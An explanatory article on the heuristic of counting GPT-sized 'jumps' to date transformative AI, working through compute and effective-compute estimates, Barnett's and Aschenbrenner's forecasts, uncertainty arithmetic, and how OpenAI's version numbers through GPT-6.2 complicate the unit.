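# Counting model jumps to date transformative AI: how the heuristic works and where it fails

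## What does it mean to count model jumps?

Counting model jumps is a rule of thumb for forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy. A forecaster names a past improvement between two AI models, judges how many more improvements of that size AI still needs, and multiplies that number by the time each one takes:

*years remaining = jumps still needed × years per jump*

With two jumps to go and two and a half years per jump, transformative AI is five years away. "Transformative AI" here means AI able to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The past improvement is usually the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two language models from the company OpenAI. (A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, and so can answer questions, write essays or produce computer code.)

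The hard part is estimating the two numbers, especially the first, which nobody can look up. The method lets a forecaster base that guess on something familiar. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had earlier tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, partly by comparison with the human brain. By late 2023, when she debated forecasts in writing with Kokotajlo and colleagues, she thought it more accurate to ask how many "GPT-N to GPT-N.5 jumps" were still needed. (Two of these make one jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.) People who have used both GPT-3 and GPT-4 have some feel for how much they differ, but few people have any feel for 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

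### Why the GPT series became the unit

OpenAI's early models improved in obvious steps. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences, but it could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles were hardly better than three sentences picked at random. GPT-3 could stay coherent over several paragraphs, correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic and learn a simple task from a few examples. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly sophisticated code, and it outscored most high school students on standard exams.

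Aschenbrenner himself calls the comparison with children "highly imperfect". GPT-4 lacked some abilities that every smart high schooler has. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI who took part in the dialogue with Cotra, cited reports that it could not play tic-tac-toe.

What mostly separated the three models was the amount of training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers carry out to train a model. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at full speed for four months, gets through about 10²² FLOP. A thousand such chips get through 10²⁵, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4. Nearly all of this compute went into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Aschenbrenner gives these estimates, which come from Epoch AI:

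| Model | Estimated training compute | Increase over the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | about 75 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 27 to 133 times |

Forecasters round both increases to 100-fold. They usually count such factors in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. A 100-fold increase is two OOMs and a 1,000-fold increase is three, so multiplying factors means adding their OOMs.

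OpenAI also used the round number. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, transcribes a company video in which a team member describes treating "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". Half a version number then stands for a factor of ten, since 10 × 10 = 100. GPT-4.5 fits that rule. Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's.

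OpenAI had produced a numbered series in which each whole number meant about 100 times more compute and an obvious gain in ability, so it was natural to treat "a GPT" as a unit of progress. Scott Alexander did so explicitly in *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, a February 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He uses "GPT-6" and "GPT-7" to mean models as far ahead of their predecessors as GPT-4 was of GPT-3, whatever OpenAI calls them.

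### What goes into a jump

Compute is a useful measure of progress only if more of it reliably improves models, as it does in pretraining. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen before. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a loss of 2 bits per word, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the loss to 1 bit. As compute grows, the loss falls along a curve that developers can predict before the training run. OpenAI checks the loss on its internal code, which the model cannot have memorized because the code has never been on the internet.

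The practical effects of a lower loss are much harder to predict. The OpenAI staff in Lockwood's transcript say that lower loss means greater intelligence, but in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". No formula links a loss of 2 bits, or 1.9, to the ability to do an accountant's job. Forecasters who count jumps instead reason by analogy that the next 100-fold increase should bring about as much improvement as the last one did.

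Models also improve because researchers find better ways to use compute. Effective compute includes these gains by measuring how much compute the older methods would have needed for the same result. Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times more compute than the last one, using improved algorithms that need only a tenth as much compute to reach any given level. The new model has 100 times the effective compute, an increase of two OOMs, although physical compute grew by only one. By this measure, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was bigger than the table shows. Aschenbrenner infers from OpenAI's prices, in a calculation he admits is naive, that algorithms may have supplied about half of the increase in effective compute.

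Two further methods have grown in importance since GPT-4. One is reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. If a model attempts a math problem ten times and gets it right twice, RL makes the reasoning in those two attempts more likely in future. For a long time, developers spent little on this later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the effect of the new RL methods with a developer who once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With these methods, the developer could reach the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough figure and varies between benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).

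The other method is inference scaling, which means using more compute each time someone runs the model, typically by letting it produce a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. On AIME, a high school math competition, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved from roughly 20% to 80% when given about 100 times more compute per problem. Developers pay for inference with every answer, rather than once as with pretraining, so a gain shown in the laboratory can still be too expensive for most work.

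### What are the jumps supposed to reach?

A number of jumps is a distance, and it needs an end point. Forecasters who talk about transformative AI use at least three.

The most literal test is economic transformation itself. Some forecasters set the bar at world output growing by more than 30% a year, others at growth in the United States above 5%. Both thresholds depend on the whole economy, so they include the time firms need to adopt the technology and build machines and buildings, as well as any delays caused by laws. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive human would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people would not start using them at once.

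Another test, which Cotra and colleagues used to compare their forecasts, is the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, those people can do entirely from a computer. It leaves out plumbing, nursing and all other physical work. It also concerns only ability. When Cotra estimated its probability, she counted AI systems that could replace remote workers, whether or not employers had adopted them. At the end of 2023, the three forecasters' median estimates were 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

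The narrowest test is the full automation of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt uses this milestone in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, June 2025), where he tries to estimate how much progress would follow in the first year after AI systems take over all research and development inside an AI company. Aschenbrenner used a similar target, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The test covers only one occupation in a handful of firms, but forecasters care about it because AI systems that do AI research could speed up all later progress. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to be using AI engineers much sooner than the rest of the economy, and Cotra agreed.

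These end points can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster believes that one more jump would automate AI research, two would automate remote jobs and three would transform the economy. At two and a half years per jump, those events are two and a half, five and seven and a half years away, and the forecaster could correctly say that one, two or three jumps remain, depending on the end point. In the dialogue, two of Erdil's medians were more than a century apart. His median for remote jobs was 40 years, or about 2063. His median for when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times more energy than today, a much more demanding test of economic change, was 2177.

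Forecasters' jump counts can therefore be compared only when they share a target. Otherwise, they may give the same count and disagree completely, or give different counts and agree. Kokotajlo and Cotra shared a target when they debated how much more training compute than GPT-4 it would take to build an AI system that could do the job of a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. Kokotajlo doubted that it would take as much as four OOMs. Cotra replied that four OOMs was "less than two GPTs" and seemed roughly right to her, since impressive abilities in the laboratory had so often taken longer than she expected to become economically valuable. Kokotajlo thought this was the wrong lesson. He attributed the delay to slow product development and thought the models could already do more than people were using them for.

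### Four assumptions behind the multiplication

Even with the target fixed, multiplying the number of jumps by the interval between them gives a sensible date only if four things are true.

1. Forecasters can define a jump well enough to recognize the next one. Up to GPT-4 this was easy, because version numbers, compute and visible ability all rose together. They have since come apart: Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and yet GPT-5 was the better model at many useful tasks, such as coding. Someone who counts compute and someone who counts ability would record that release differently.

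2. Equal jumps bring equal progress toward the target. There is some support for this in the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI reports that it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is fairly even, though Epoch AI adds that no single objective measure of long-term progress exists. Longer tasks are also not the same thing as more kinds of work. Erdil expected training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years, which is between one and two and a half jumps of raw compute beyond GPT-4, and did not expect them to be enough. He thought the resulting systems would be very good at some things and strangely incompetent at others, which would keep them from replacing people throughout the economy.

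3. Jumps arrive at a steady pace. Cost is one reason for doubt. From the training costs of past models, Alexander reckoned that each GPT costs about 30 times more than the one before, which leads to $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. Cotra likewise expected progress to slow once developers could no longer simply buy more of the existing supply of chips and had to wait for new factories. Kokotajlo saw a force in the opposite direction: with AI engineers of the kind he had in mind, he thought, his own team at OpenAI could go something like ten times faster. If both are right, the interval first lengthens and then shrinks, and an average of past intervals is a poor guide to either period.

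4. Gains from different methods can go into one total. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, the writer Benjamin Todd divides recent progress among four drivers: bigger pretraining runs, RL that teaches models to reason, more compute for each question, and software that lets a model act as an agent and complete complex tasks. A forecaster who wants a single count has to convert all four into the same unit. The tenfold saving from RL in Epoch AI's illustration looks like half a jump, because a factor of ten in pretraining is half a jump. But extra pretraining tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas some of the other methods help only with certain tasks. Access to a calculator can be worth a great deal of pretraining on arithmetic problems and nothing at all on an essay.

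## How is a number of jumps turned into a date?

Multiplying jumps by years per jump is a roundabout way of dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the number of OOMs of effective compute between today's models and transformative AI. The speed is the number of OOMs that developers gain each year. Four quantities are enough to write this down:

- *R* is the effective compute that transformative AI requires, as a power of ten. If it requires 10³² FLOP, *R* is 32.
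- *x* is the effective compute of today's best model, also as a power of ten.
- *J* is the size of one jump, in OOMs.
- *g* is the number of OOMs gained per year.

The count and the interval follow from these, and so does the wait:

*jumps still needed = (R − x) / J*

*years per jump = J / g*

*years remaining = (R − x) / J × J / g = (R − x) / g*

The size chosen for a jump doesn't affect the date, because larger jumps are fewer but take proportionally longer. Suppose transformative AI is 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away and developers gain 1 OOM a year. A forecaster who defines a jump as 2 OOMs expects three jumps, two years apart, and one who defines it as 3 OOMs expects two jumps, three years apart, so both forecast six years.

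The definition of a jump does affect the date if a forecaster counts jumps of one size but uses the interval between jumps of another. Counting three small jumps at the three-year interval for large ones gives nine years instead of six, and counting two large jumps at the two-year interval for small ones gives four instead of six. In general, the estimate is off by a factor equal to the ratio of the two jump sizes.

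That slip is easiest to make when the count is a judgement of ability. Someone who has used both GPT-3 and GPT-4 might feel that two more improvements of that size would be enough for transformative AI. GPT-3 came out on 28 May 2020 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 2.8 years apart, so the wait is 5.6 years. This is consistent because the count and the interval are based on the same pair of models. But suppose OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to its reasoning model o1, which it previewed 18 months after GPT-4. A forecaster who takes the interval from version numbers might then have cut the wait to three years, although the name would not have changed how much improvement was still needed.

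The cancellation works for a forecaster who already has a value for *R*. But someone who starts from a feeling that "two more jumps" are needed has to choose a *J* to get *R*. With jumps of 2 OOMs, the requirement is 4 OOMs above today's level, and with jumps of 3 OOMs it is 6.

### A disagreement about five jumps or two

A 2023 exchange shows how much of a disagreement can come from the unit. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, had argued that compute is the main driver of AI progress and that forecasters can use it to date transformative AI. One of his tools was the "Direct Approach", which estimates *R* from pretraining loss.

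The idea is that if nobody can tell an AI system's scientific papers from a scientist's, the system must be at least as competent as the scientist. A model's loss determines how much text a perfect judge would need to read to spot the difference. Human judges need more, and Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median guess of about 53 times more. As compute grows and loss falls, the amount of text needed grows until it exceeds the length of a typical paper. The compute at that point is a soft upper bound on the compute needed to match the scientist, because developers may find a way to reach that competence with less compute than imitating human writing takes.

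A commenter judged that the resulting distribution peaked at around 10³⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gap was 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or five jumps of 2 OOMs each. The commenter thought this was far too many and preferred "2 GPT jumps / +4 OOMs", about the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Barnett answered that the distribution was not his own view, which was centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. He also thought the commenter's jump was too small, because GPT-3 to GPT-4 was plausibly more like 3 OOMs in effective compute. Seven OOMs divided by three is about 2.3 jumps, which he said was in line with his intuition.

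Two changes reduced the count from 5 to 2.3. Lowering the requirement from 10³⁵ to 10³² FLOP shortens the distance from 10 OOMs to 7, which divides the count by 1.43 and leaves 3.5 jumps. Enlarging the jump from 2 OOMs to 3 then divides the count by 1.5. In proportional terms, slightly more than half of the reduction came from using a larger unit, which doesn't bring transformative AI any closer.

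The remaining gap, between 2.3 jumps and 2, may be larger than it looks, depending on which half of "2 GPT jumps / +4 OOMs" the commenter meant. Four OOMs beyond GPT-4 is 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of Barnett's figure. Two jumps of 3 OOMs each would give 10³¹ FLOP, only ten times less than his.

Multiplying the number of jumps by 2.8 years per jump gives 14 years for five jumps, 6.5 for Barnett's 2.3 and 5.6 for two. Counted from GPT-4's release, those periods end in 2037, 2029 and 2028.

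The 14-year figure mixes units. The requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP assumes the algorithms of the time, so better algorithms bring it nearer just as bigger training runs do. If Barnett is right about the size of the jump, developers gained 3 OOMs of effective compute in those 2.8 years, of which roughly 2 came from physical compute. Five jumps is an effective distance divided by a physical jump. At 3 OOMs per 2.8 years, 10 OOMs take 9.3 years, and the mistake adds almost five. (Fourteen years would be right if algorithms stopped improving altogether.)

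The table applies Barnett's rate to the three requirements. Its last column repeats the mistake by allowing 2.8 years for each jump of 2 OOMs.

| Requirement | OOMs beyond GPT-4 | Jumps of 2 OOMs | Jumps of 3 OOMs | Wait, matching units | Wait, mixed units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 9.3 years | 14 years |
| 10³² FLOP | 7 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 6.5 years | 9.8 years |
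| 10²⁹ FLOP | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |

A forecaster can still use jumps of 2 OOMs if the time between jumps shrinks to match. At the same rate, each jump takes about 1.9 years, and five take 9.3 years.

### Aschenbrenner's calculation

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worked in the other direction. He started with a date, the end of 2027, and estimated how many OOMs developers would gain by then. He compared this gain with the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is about two jumps of the usual size. He reasoned that another improvement that large would take AI from the level of a smart high schooler to being able to do an expert's job.

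The first trend he used was growth in the physical compute behind the leading models, which had been about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for a decade and a half. The second was improvement in algorithms, which had contributed about another 0.5 OOMs a year. The best evidence for the second number came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given accuracy fell at that rate between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

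| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

The two trends alone fall slightly short of his best guess of 5 OOMs. Each adds half an OOM a year, so over the four years he names they add 4 OOMs, which is less than even the low estimate of the earlier improvement. To reach 5, physical compute has to grow by 3 OOMs, near the top of its range. He considered this plausible because of rumours that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion. Counting from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 also narrows the gap, because that period is closer to five years than four and would bring 4.8 OOMs at 1 OOM a year.

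His ranges allow quite different outcomes. If developers gain 3 OOMs and the earlier improvement was worth 6, AI advances half as far as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If they gain 6 and the earlier improvement was worth 4.5, AI advances a third further than it did then.

Aschenbrenner also expected progress from what he calls "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples are letting a model reason step by step and giving it tools, a longer memory for the task at hand or a way to operate a computer. He thought these gains were roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms, but he left them out of the OOM total because they were hard to put on the same scale. His conclusion still depends on them, since more effective compute gives a better chatbot, and he relied on unhobbling to turn that chatbot into an agent that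 could work on a project for weeks like a remote employee. The forecast, which has a year still to run, therefore combines a count in OOMs with a second improvement that he did not quantify.

### How uncertain is the date?

Barnett gave his requirement of 10³² FLOP a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs, or one jump. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, there is a two-thirds chance that the requirement is between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ FLOP, or between 1.3 and 3.3 jumps beyond GPT-4. The commenter had preferred one end of this range and rejected the other, so Barnett's uncertainty covered the whole dispute. At his rate, the range corresponds to a wait of 3.7 to 9.3 years, with a one-in-three chance that the wait is shorter or longer than that.

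The speed is also uncertain, almost entirely because of algorithms. Physical compute is comparatively well measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold (0.6 to 0.8 OOMs).

For algorithms, the estimates disagree widely:

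- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an improvement in efficiency of two to six times a year, or 0.3 to 0.8 OOMs.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores for model ability with training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is six times a year, but different ways of fitting the data give anything from no improvement to 50 times. Among models with the best algorithms of their day, the central estimate is nine.
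- In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, from February 2026, the best guess is ten times a year, with an 80% interval of two to 50. This one covers better training data and the later stages of training as well as algorithms in the narrow sense.

Combined with 0.7 OOMs a year from compute, the last of these estimates gives a *g* of about 1.7 OOMs a year, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.4. At that best guess, 7 OOMs would take about four years. It would take about seven years at the slow end of the interval and three at the fast end. This range reflects uncertainty about the speed only, not about the requirement.

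Adding the two rates also assumes that each would continue without the other, which may be false. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) indicate that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. So part of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from applying a few old ones at larger scale. If training runs stopped growing, a forecaster would have to reduce both parts of *g*. It is unclear by how much, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate five OOMs beyond that.

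The same uncertainty affects *x*, so it can't simply be looked up. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Barnett's requirement assumes 2023 algorithms, so a fair comparison must include the gains in algorithmic efficiency over the 2.3 years after GPT-4. If efficiency doubled each year, the run was equivalent to about 10²⁷·⁴ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. If it grew 10 times a year, the equivalent was 10²⁹ FLOP, and at 50 times a year it was 10³⁰·⁶. That leaves 4.6, 3 or 1.4 OOMs to reach 10³², which is about one and a half jumps, one jump or half a jump by Barnett's measure.

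### Combining the uncertainties

Suppose a forecaster is uncertain about both the number of jumps left and how long each one takes. The forecaster assigns a 25% probability to one remaining jump, 50% to two and 25% to four. Each jump is equally likely to take two years or four, independent of how many remain.

| Wait | How it comes about | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | one jump of 2 years | 12.5% |
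| 4 years | one jump of 4 years, or two of 2 | 37.5% |
| 8 years | two jumps of 4 years, or four of 2 | 37.5% |
| 16 years | four jumps of 4 years | 12.5% |

The obvious single estimate is six years, based on two jumps of three years each. But with one to four jumps of two to four years each, the wait could be anywhere from two to 16 years. That range is eightfold because the fourfold range in the number of jumps is multiplied by the twofold range in the interval.

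This range can be too wide if the forecaster treats the number of jumps and the years per jump as independent. Suppose the forecaster is sure that 8 OOMs remain and that developers gain 1 a year, but hasn't decided whether a jump is 2 OOMs or 4. The wait is eight years either way, as four jumps of two years or two jumps of four years. Combining the two ranges freely gives anything from four years to 16, and all of that spread comes from doubt about what "jump" means, which should cancel out. It is safer to state uncertainty about the distance in OOMs and the speed in OOMs per year, and leave jumps out until the end.

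In an addendum, Aschenbrenner says he once thought it arbitrary to expect transformative AI in this decade rather than another. He changed his mind when he decided that people should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. He expected about 10 OOMs of progress in the 2020s. After that, he thought, several sources of growth would run out, because developers could not spend much more than a trillion dollars on a cluster and chips would already be fully specialised for AI. Even in its best years, ordinary chip improvement brought only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. If each OOM is equally likely to be the one that makes transformative AI possible, most of the probability falls in the years when OOMs go by quickly.

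The same reasoning produces a long tail. A requirement 3 OOMs higher than expected adds three years at a pace of 1 OOM a year, but 24 years at 1.25 OOMs a decade.

Epoch AI put this into a simulation in 2023. For each year, its interactive model calculates the available effective compute by multiplying the money spent on the largest training run, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the gain from better algorithms. Transformative AI arrives in the first year when this exceeds the requirement. The calculation is the formula above, except that the growth rate can change. The model caps spending at a certain share of world output, and gains from algorithms approach a limit. The model runs many times with random inputs, and the probability of arrival by a given year is the share of runs that have exceeded the requirement by then. The median was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025. The 90% point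 was not until 2084, because runs that don't exceed the requirement while compute is growing fast can take decades longer.

### Why Barnett's own median was 2045

With 7 orders of magnitude to go, Barnett's arithmetic gives 2029, but his published median was 2045. The most likely year in his probability distribution was 2029, but he gave transformative AI only an 18% chance of arriving before 2030.

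Part of the difference comes from the assumed growth rate. The 6.5-year wait is based on effective compute continuing to grow at about 1.1 OOMs a year, as it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Barnett expected slower growth, noting that the largest training run had grown by only about 0.33 OOMs a year from 2017 to 2023. He also treated algorithms as doubling in efficiency each year, which adds 0.3 OOMs. At that combined rate, 7 OOMs take 11 years, which alone moves the date to 2034.

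A trained model would not by itself meet Barnett's main test for transformative AI, which was world output at least 30% above its previous yearly peak. He allowed three to nine months for pretraining, six to twelve months for further training and safety checks, and one to three years for deployment, even without regulation. Limited hardware was part of the reason. He estimated that all the AI chips in the world in 2023 could perform at most 10²² operations a second. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵, those chips could run about 10 million artificial workers, compared with a human labour force of about 3 billion. A new chip factory takes about three years to build.

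Barnett also added about four years for robots, because most of the world's work has a physical component and he thought general-purpose robots were still unimpressive. With these allowances, and assuming no wars, heavy regulation or other large disruption, he expected transformative AI within 15 years.

The last step, from 15 years to more than 20, allowed for the disruptions themselves and the chance that the whole framework was wrong. He thought regulation was the delay most likely to be substantial. The formula *(R − x) / g* includes none of this, because it gives the date when developers could train the system if nothing delayed them.

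Commenters criticized these allowances from opposite directions. One thought Barnett had left out the most important step. The first system to meet the compute requirement might be very expensive and very uneven, and could take years or decades to affect world output. Barnett conceded that he had not discussed this, though he thought the long tail of his distribution allowed for it. Another commenter argued that Barnett was too sure there would be delays. Regulation might be slow or absent, and if AI systems first automated AI research inside a few companies, progress would need neither robots nor wide deployment. This commenter also objected that doubt about a model should make extreme probabilities less extreme, yet Barnett had originally given transformative AI only a 2% chance before 2030. He raised it to 5% and later to 18%, but the final figure is partly a result of the software he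 used to draw the curve. Its sliders could not combine a very low probability before 2027 with a steep rise afterwards, so he accepted more probability in the early years than he actually believed.

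## What counts as one jump?

Forecasters can define one jump in four ways: a new whole version number, a 100-fold increase in training compute, an increase in effective compute as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or a benchmark gain as large as the one between those two models. All four definitions give one jump, or close to it, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but they give anywhere from half a jump to almost three for the period since GPT-4.

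### Version numbers

Anyone can count version numbers without estimating anything. Cotra's "GPT-N to GPT-N.5" uses OpenAI's numbering, and people arguing about timelines on forums often use release dates.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous whole number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 |
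| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | about 400 |

Up to GPT-4, the wait for each new GPT model was about twice as long as the one before. In early 2025 a forum commenter extrapolated this pattern to a GPT-5 release on 20 September 2028. One more doubling would have put GPT-6 in about 2039. OpenAI released GPT-5 three years ahead of that schedule and GPT-6 only 13 months later.

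The pattern was fragile because OpenAI chooses which model gets the next number. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. Had OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "GPT-5" in February 2025, the wait after GPT-4 would have been 716 days instead of 877, and the new model would have been much weaker. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5 scores 150.

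GPT‑5 was released as a system of three parts rather than a single larger model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them.

Version numbers have since multiplied, and OpenAI went through nine between November 2025 and November 2026: GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, then GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. One number can also cover several models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions both a GPT-6.1 Sol and a GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November as two models, Astra and Sol, and OpenAI charges developers four times as much for Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Google also uses one number for several models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score for Gemini 4 Argon on 23 October,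 and by 26 November Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) had tested Gemini 4 Neon in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

A higher number doesn't guarantee a better model, either. Epoch AI's scores for the GPT-5 series include these:

| Model | Release | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 |
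| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 143.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 |

A higher version number doesn't always mean a higher score. GPT-5.5 Instant scores six points below GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna is level with GPT-5.4. The step to a new whole number was also about the same size as some steps between decimals. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. That is a gain of four points, compared with 3.7 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

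Alexander avoided this problem by ignoring OpenAI's names and going by the size of the improvement, but that leaves the question of how to measure improvement.

### A hundred times more training compute

Barnett's commenter measured jumps in raw compute, and so did OpenAI when it numbered its early models. Compute is a physical quantity, so renaming a model doesn't change it. But outsiders can only estimate it roughly.

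| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 10 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 to 62 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 to 8 |

The GPT-4.5 row multiplies the GPT-4 range by ten, following Karpathy's figure. The result fits Epoch AI's guess that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. The GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures come from Epoch AI, which labels both "speculative".

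By these estimates, GPT-4.5 was half a jump. GPT-5 was between a tenth and half a jump beyond GPT-4, and behind GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to keep up with the earlier pattern, 15 times Epoch AI's estimate of what it used.

OpenAI abandoned the pattern even though extra pretraining still worked. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tests whether it did with eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within an eight-month period in 2024. The models used nearly the same algorithms but differed greatly in size, so they show how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute alone. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as that relationship predicts when extrapolated from GPT-4.

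It was an awkward model to build and sell, though. No single cluster had enough compute, so OpenAI had to spread the training across several. Lockwood notes that OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, probably because of its size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scored four points higher on the ECI and was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

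By then, OpenAI had found that new RL methods were a cheaper way to improve its models. According to Epoch AI, tripling the small post-training budget with these methods helped at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. But applying them to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for under pressure from competitors, so it used a smaller model.

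The best model and the largest model can therefore be very different. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. GPT-5 scored three points higher than Grok 4 on the ECI with an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores within a point of GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is near the bottom of the range for GPT-4, so in raw compute the model may not be a jump over GPT-4.

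It is also not entirely clear which compute to count. The figures above cover only the final training run. With experiments included, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on research compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model that generated its training data. A forecaster who includes it might count GPT-5 as an increase in compute over GPT-4.5 instead of a decrease.

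Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, using more compute than it had for GPT-4.5. The largest run with a known estimate is still Grok 4's, which puts the frontier 0.5 to 0.9 jumps beyond GPT-4. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they were about 370 times the size of GPT-4's by November 2026, or 1.3 jumps beyond it.

### Effective compute

Barnett, Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt all use effective compute, and GPT-5 looks much less odd in this unit. If GPT-4 used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, near the middle of its range, GPT-5's physical compute is 3.7 times GPT-4's, an increase of 0.6 OOMs. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, the 2.4 years between the two models add another 2.4 OOMs, for a total of 3 OOMs, which is one jump by Barnett's measure. If efficiency only doubled each year, the total is 1.3 OOMs, less than half a jump.

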